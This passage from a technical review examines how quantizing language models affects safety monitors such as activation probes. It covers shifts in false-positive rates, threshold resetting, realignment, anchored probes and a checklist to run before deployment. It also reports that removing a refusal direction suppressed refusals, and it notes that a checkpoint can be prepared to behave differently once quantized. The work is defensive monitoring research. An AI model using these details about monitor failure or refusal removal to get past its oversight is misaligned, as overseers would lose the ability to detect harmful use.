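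Even without steering, NF4 quantization raised the average toxicity score by 12% in Granite and 8% in Gemma, although the rise in Gemma was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A model may therefore be more toxic after quantization than at 16 bits, even if the steering vector transfers successfully.

These results may not extend to refusal. The models had only about 2 billion parameters and no chat training. Toxicity also depends heavily on particular words, whereas refusal requires a model to judge the purpose of a request. The main classifier was trained on the same collection of comments as the vectors, so its scores may favor exactly the changes the vectors make. The 32-cluster version also beat the single vector on two other classifiers in Granite, but on only one of them in Gemma.

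Some evidence that refusal directions transfer comes from pruning. Chhabra and Khalili took the original model's refusal direction and slightly strengthened it in the weights of one layer of the pruned model. In a pruned Llama-2-7B, this reduced the success rate of adversarial suffix attacks by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. The pruned model's own refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.539 with the original, so a full-precision direction can be useful even when similarity is low. Chhabra and Khalili did not test this on quantized models.

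Varshney tested whether a refusal direction carries over to quantized models by applying the full-precision direction to 16-bit and quantized versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and generating 45,000 replies. Removing the direction suppressed a large share of refusals of harmful requests at every bit width. Adding it at one strength made the models refuse nearly all harmless prompts.

Varshney has not published the rates because the experiment counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". In a pilot, this method counted 24 replies to harmless prompts as refusals, but 23 of them were replies such as an apology that the user had not supplied a passage to summarise. A loading error had left the passages out, and after Varshney fixed it, the apparent refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 37.5% to 5%. Varshney plans to compare the phrase search with 200 hand-assigned labels before releasing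 the rates.

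## What to measure and recalibrate before deployment

After quantizing a monitored model, an operator has to decide how thoroughly to test the monitor before deployment. Duan recommends spot checks after quantization and reserves full revalidation for fine-tuning. Shire and Kim recommend remeasuring the false-positive rate after every update. A developer can also avoid a mismatch between the probe and the served model by training the probe on that model from the start.

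### What each policy costs

Duan bases this advice on the benchmark, where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.33% of cells for any group of quantization methods. The risk is low, but Duan considers it high enough to justify testing.

| Policy | Data needed | Work for each quantized copy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check of AUROC | About 300 labelled prompts, if the check is the size of Duan's test sets | One pass through the model | A shift common to all scores |
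| New measurement of the false-positive rate | At least 1,000 stored benign prompts | One pass through the model | Lost detections |
| Probe trained on the served model | 1,000 to 4,000 labelled prompts, plus benign prompts for the threshold | One pass and a new fit | Threshold errors, unless the developer tests on further prompts |

Computation is a small part of the work. Running 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each through a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 7 billion × 2 million, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶, operations. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, this takes a processor about five minutes, because the model only processes the prompts and generates no answers. The policies differ more in the data they require. Benign prompts are plentiful, but labelled harmful ones are scarce and often sensitive.

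Training a probe on the served model takes less work if the team kept its labelled prompts. The old labels still apply, because whether a prompt is harmful or benign doesn't depend on the model. A linear probe for Qwen2.5-7B has only 3,585 parameters, so storing one for each format takes very little space. The usual obstacle is that whoever quantizes the model may not have the training prompts.

Duan built a predictor to help operators with many monitors decide which to test first after a model update. It ranks the monitors by expected loss of AUROC, using facts such as each probe's layer, its original AUROC and the distance between the two classes. When Duan withheld a whole family of updates from the predictor's training, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. The predictor doesn't cover changes in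 the alarm rate.

### Scoring the same prompts through both models

Quantization is easier to check than most updates because the operator usually has both versions and can feed them identical text. The operator runs each stored prompt through the 16-bit model and the quantized copy to be served, applies the frozen probe at the same layer and token positions, and saves the two scores as a pair.

Scoring the same prompts with both models makes small shifts much easier to measure. Suppose each model's scores on benign prompts have a standard deviation of 1, and the two scores for a prompt correlate at 0.98. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the average shift is about 0.012. If the two models had scored different sets of 1,000 prompts, the margin would be about 0.088, and a shift of 0.05 could go unnoticed.

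To learn what kind of change has occurred, Varshney recommends regressing the quantized model's scores on the original ones:

quantized score = a + c × (original score) + e

Here a is a common shift, c is a change of scale and e is the remainder, which varies from prompt to prompt. If e is small, the prompts are still in nearly the same order, and a new threshold will correct for a and c. If e is large compared with the gap between harmful and benign scores, rounding has mixed the two groups' scores and no threshold can restore the separation. Fitting the equation separately to harmful and benign prompts is useful because a shift that differs between the two groups can narrow the gap even when e is small.

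The probe's own confidence is a poor substitute for this comparison, because it can stay high when the probe fails badly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added small artificial disturbances to the embeddings that safety classifiers read. A disturbance of about one degree cut AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, but average confidence fell by only 14%. The classifiers made 72% of their errors with high confidence. Rounding seems to be much less harmful than these disturbances. The last-layer activations of one 4-bit Llama model differed from the originals by about 11 degrees, yet frozen probes on other 4-bit models have mostly kept their ranking.

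### Counting changed verdicts

The same pairs of scores show which prompts crossed the threshold in either direction. The total number of alarms can hide these changes because new alarms offset lost ones. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured the same effect in benchmark answers across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The share of items that switched between right and wrong was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

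Flips also help to show whether a change in the total is real. Say a probe raises 100 alarms at 16 bits and 130 at 4 bits, each time on 10,000 benign prompts. If the two runs used different prompts, chance could plausibly explain the gap. With the same prompts, the operator might find 45 new alarms and 15 lost ones. If quantization had no overall effect, each of these 60 flips would be equally likely to go either way, so about 30 would be new alarms, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The observed 45 is almost four standard deviations above 30, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance.

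Showing that the rate has not changed by much takes more planning. Singh gives the number of items needed to show that two models differ by less than a margin m:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)²

where p is the share of items on which the two verdicts differ. The constants give an 80% chance of passing the test at the 5% level if there is truly no difference. With flips on 0.6% of prompts, as in the example, showing that a 1% false-positive rate has moved by less than 0.25 percentage points takes about 5,900 prompts. Scoring separate sets would take about 19,600 for each model. Both figures rise if there is a real difference.

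The operator has to choose m before seeing the results, or almost any change can be called acceptable afterwards. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

Singh's controlled experiment is also a reason to test the exact file that will be deployed. Singh quantized the same models with GPTQ and AWQ several times, each time with a different random draw from the same sample text. In five of eight comparisons, changing the draw alone reversed which method scored higher, so test results from one GPTQ copy may not hold exactly for another. Someone can also prepare a checkpoint to behave differently once it is quantized, which is another reason to run safety tests on the served version.

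### Estimating the alarm rate from the mean and spread

At a 1% threshold, 1,000 benign prompts produce only about ten alarms, so a direct count ignores most of the information in the scores. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses all of them. They take the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the stored benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, and assume that both sets follow bell curves. For a threshold T, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

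[1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

If the scores started with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and now have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1.05, a threshold of 2.326 is only 2.02 standard deviations above the new mean. An estimated 2.1% of scores now exceed the threshold, compared with 1% before. Shire and Kim flag a change when the ratio of the new rate to the old one is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

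They compared this estimate with other checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. A good check flags the cases where the real rate had at least doubled or halved and clears the rest:

| Check on the stored prompts | Damaged cases flagged | Other cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of alarms | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
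| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The estimate was about as accurate as the count. The general test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) caught slightly more failures but flagged nearly half of the harmless cases, because it is sensitive to changes that have little effect near the threshold.

None of the 156 cases involved quantization. Most came from updates that turned a base model into a chat model, which often changed the alarm rate a lot. If quantization causes smaller changes, more cases will lie close to the cut-offs and all of these checks will be wrong more often. The estimate can also be too sensitive. When Shire and Kim shifted every score by fixed amounts, the estimate flagged 95% of the damaged cases but cleared only 57% of the others. An operator should therefore confirm a flag by counting alarms on a larger set of prompts.

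### How many benign prompts are enough

With 1,000 benign prompts and a true false-positive rate of 1%, the expected number of alarms is 10, but chance alone can produce anything from about 4 to 17. The table gives the 95% range for other rates and for a larger sample:

| True false-positive rate | Alarms on 1,000 prompts | Alarms on 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1–10 | 37–64 |
| 1% | 4–17 | 81–120 |
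| 1.5% | 8–23 | 126–174 |
| 2% | 12–29 | 173–228 |

On 1,000 prompts, fifteen alarms could mean that the rate is still 1% or has doubled, and eight could mean that it is still 1% or has halved. Using 10,000 prompts makes the estimate about three times as precise, so the ranges for 1% and 1.5% no longer overlap and the operator can tell the two rates apart.

Measuring a probe's detection rate requires a separate sample of harmful prompts. If a probe catches 75% of harmful prompts, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with a sample of 200 and about 2.7 points with 1,000. It also helps to keep labelled examples from every category of harm. In Shire and Kim's experiment with deliberately altered models, checks on benign scores and overall AUROC missed some losses of detection confined to one category, but tests on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed them.

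### Re-setting the threshold

If the alarm rate has changed, the simplest repair is to keep the probe's weights and choose a new threshold. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the served model and sets the threshold from the new scores as before, for instance at the tenth-highest of 1,000. This requires no new labels, but the operator must have kept the prompts, not just their old scores.

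Shire and Kim tested re-setting the threshold on nine cells, eight of which had at least doubled their false-positive rate. On average, this brought the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For a probe that was a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, it brought the rate within a factor of two of the target in all nine cells.

Each of these figures is an average over many random splits of the prompts, but an operator sets the threshold from only one. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true false-positive rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. If it is the hundredth-highest of 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

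Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. In the Mistral-7B update that raised the false-positive rate to 15%, detection rose from 40% to 79% at the frozen threshold but was only 35% at the new one. On a second dataset, detection fell from 71% before the update to 63% after the reset. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

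Accuracy after a re-set with benign prompts can be much lower when training has damaged the model's safety behaviour. In the attacked models from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, it ranged from 45% to 97%, depending on the model, layer and training run.

Shire and Kim did not test quantized models. But the new threshold is set from the served model's own scores on benign prompts, so new benign prompts of the same kind should exceed it at about the intended rate, whatever changed the scores. Detection may not recover, so it has to be measured.

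A threshold needs to be set on benign prompts similar to those users will send. One set on simple trivia questions may be far too low for users who ask about medicine or computer security. Harmful prompts mislabelled as benign can also push a strict threshold too high, because it depends on the highest scores. If a threshold is set to flag 1% of 10,000 supposedly benign prompts, but 50 of them are really harmful and score near the top, only about 50 benign prompts will lie above it, and the true false-positive rate will be about 0.5%. Operators can reduce this error by reading the highest-scoring prompts before setting the threshold. Stored prompts also need protection from tampering, since someone could raise the threshold by deliberately adding a few harmful ones.

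An operator without a benign set can use unlabelled traffic to reset the threshold. If the old threshold was the 20th-highest of 1,000 scores on the original model, the new one is the 20th-highest of 1,000 scores on the served model. In Shire and Kim's tests, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, because the extra harmful prompts took up the top ranks. After quantization, the operator can avoid this by running the same saved traffic through both models.

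Many probes subtract each activation value's average and divide by its standard deviation before scoring. An operator could recompute both on the updated model, but this is less reliable. When they were recomputed on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. On ordinary traffic, 99% of it benign, the rate was about 5 to 24 times its target. The original average lay halfway between the two classes, but the average of ordinary traffic lies almost in the middle of the benign class, so typical benign prompts get scores that used to be borderline.

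### Realigning the activations

Realignment tries to undo the drift before the probe reads the activations. The operator runs unlabelled prompts through both models and finds a matrix A that maps the updated model's activations h′ as closely as possible to the originals h:

minimise the sum of ‖A h′ − h‖² over all prompts

The frozen probe then computes w · (A h′) + b. Because w · (A h′) equals (Aᵀw) · h′, the operator can calculate Aᵀw once and use it as the new probe weights. Realigning a linear probe therefore amounts to finding new weights without labels, and it adds no work when the model is running.

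Duan tested this repair on 216 cells. In 105 of them the frozen probe had not lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but many results were well above it. Privacy monitors had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, from an original 0.855. When Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation instead, the probes got worse, so the improvement came from matching the activations correctly.

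Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate as well as the ranking. They realigned probes in 27 cases, drawn from model releases, post-training steps and LoRA fine-tunes, and kept the original threshold. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when they fitted the map A with ridge regression, which penalises large entries, and in 13 cases when they restricted the map to rotations and reflections. Every realigned probe still counted as good under an extended version of Duan's AUROC criteria.

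The two results are compatible, because a map can make harmful prompts score above benign ones again without returning the scores to their old level. Ridge regression may also shrink the scores. Shire and Kim fitted the maps on 1,000 prompts, but the models have thousands of activation values, so the data leave much of A undetermined and the penalty pushes that part towards zero. Their tests of whether shrinkage explains the errors gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, an operator who realigns a probe still has to measure the alarm rate and probably has to reset the threshold.

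Neither paper reports testing realignment on a model that had only been quantized. Duan's repair experiment covered three updates, and those named in the results are fine-tunes. Realignment is also less useful after quantization, because frozen probes have mostly kept their ranking of inputs. If only the alarm rate has changed, setting a new threshold is a simpler and more direct repair.

### Anchored probes

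A developer can also design the probe to be less sensitive to drift. Bakker and Louizos do this with anchors, a fixed set of example prompts whose activations serve as reference points. For a new prompt with activation h, they calculate its angle to each anchor activation aᵢ:

rᵢ = arccos(h · aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖))

The probe takes the list of angles as input instead of h. Multiplying h by a constant doesn't change the angles, so the overall size of the activations has no effect on the probe. A local anchored probe uses activations from one layer, while a global one joins the activations from several layers into one vector before calculating the angles.

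Bakker and Louizos compared both kinds with standard probes in their test of quantized models, which involved no fine-tuning. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points:

| Model | Quantization | Standard probe | Global anchored | Local anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | NF4 | −3.6 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | INT8 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NF4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
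| Qwen2.5-7B | INT8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Global anchoring removed most of the loss in the 3B model. The 7B model had almost no loss to remove, and local anchoring did slightly worse there than a standard probe under NF4.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the anchors. The global probe read six layers, while each standard probe read only one, and most of the standard probes' loss in the 3B model occurred at a single layer. Reading several layers could reduce that loss even without anchors. The comparison doesn't include a single standard probe trained on all six layers, which would separate the two explanations.

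Anchoring clearly increased the loss of AUROC in some fine-tuned models. After one LoRA update to the 7B model, standard probes lost 8.1 points, local anchored probes lost 13.0 and global anchored probes lost only 0.3. Bakker and Louizos also tried recalculating the anchor activations with the updated model, hoping that the anchors and the new prompts would drift together. This roughly halved the local probes' loss on the 7B model, to 6.7 points, but it raised the global probes' loss from 3.6 points to 6.5 on the 3B model after LoRA training on 512 examples.

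These tests measured only AUROC, so it is not known whether anchored probes keep their alarm rate after quantization. Drift shared by all prompts could still change the angles and therefore the scores. Operators also can't convert an existing probe to an anchored one, because anchored probes have to be trained that way from the start.

### Retraining on the served model

Retraining corrects both the probe's direction and its threshold. The developer runs the labelled prompts through the served model, fits new probe weights, and sets a threshold on benign prompts held out from training. Holding them out is essential because a probe with more weights than training prompts can often separate its training set perfectly, which gives the benign prompts in that set unusually low scores. A threshold based on those scores would be too low and would cause too many false alarms on new prompts.

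Refitting a probe may bring little benefit if the old one still ranks prompts well. Shire and Kim refitted probes on updated models and found that AUROC typically changed by only 0.002. Retraining helped much more in Duan's fine-tuned models, where the frozen probes had lost their ability to rank prompts and new ones recovered nearly all of it. After quantization, most monitors appear closer to Shire and Kim's case, although a small model such as Qwen2.5-3B may have individual layers where refitting is worthwhile.

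Retraining a probe can't recover information that rounding has removed from the activations. If the retrained probe is also inaccurate, the developer can try probing another layer, using a less aggressive quantization method or keeping more bits.

### A procedure before deployment

The steps below are for a monitor trained at 16 bits. They start with the tests that take the least effort and move to retraining only if those tests show it is needed.

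| Step | What to do | Evidence on quantized models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the target false-positive rate and the largest change you will accept. | None needed, since this is a decision |
| 2 | Run the same labelled prompts through the 16-bit model and the exact copy you will serve, and compare AUROC. | Direct (Duan; Bakker and Louizos) |
| 3 | Run about 10,000 benign prompts through both models. Count the alarms and the changed verdicts. | Partial: Singh counted changed answers, not alarms |
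| 4 | If the rate has moved too far, re-set the threshold on half of the benign prompts and check it on the other half. | Indirect: Shire and Kim tested new releases |
| 5 | Measure detection at the final threshold, using harmful prompts from every category. | Indirect, from the same experiments |
| 6 | If AUROC or detection is too low, retrain the probe on the served model and repeat steps 3 to 5. | Direct for lie detectors, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 4-bit models |
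| 7 | If the monitor reads replies, repeat the tests on replies that the served model writes, with new labels. | Indirect: Khatri compared 16-bit and 32-bit formats |
| 8 | Test the served model's refusals separately. | Direct: Kadadekar found large losses in some 4-bit copies |

The operator should start again from step 2 whenever someone quantizes the model anew, even with the same method and bit width.
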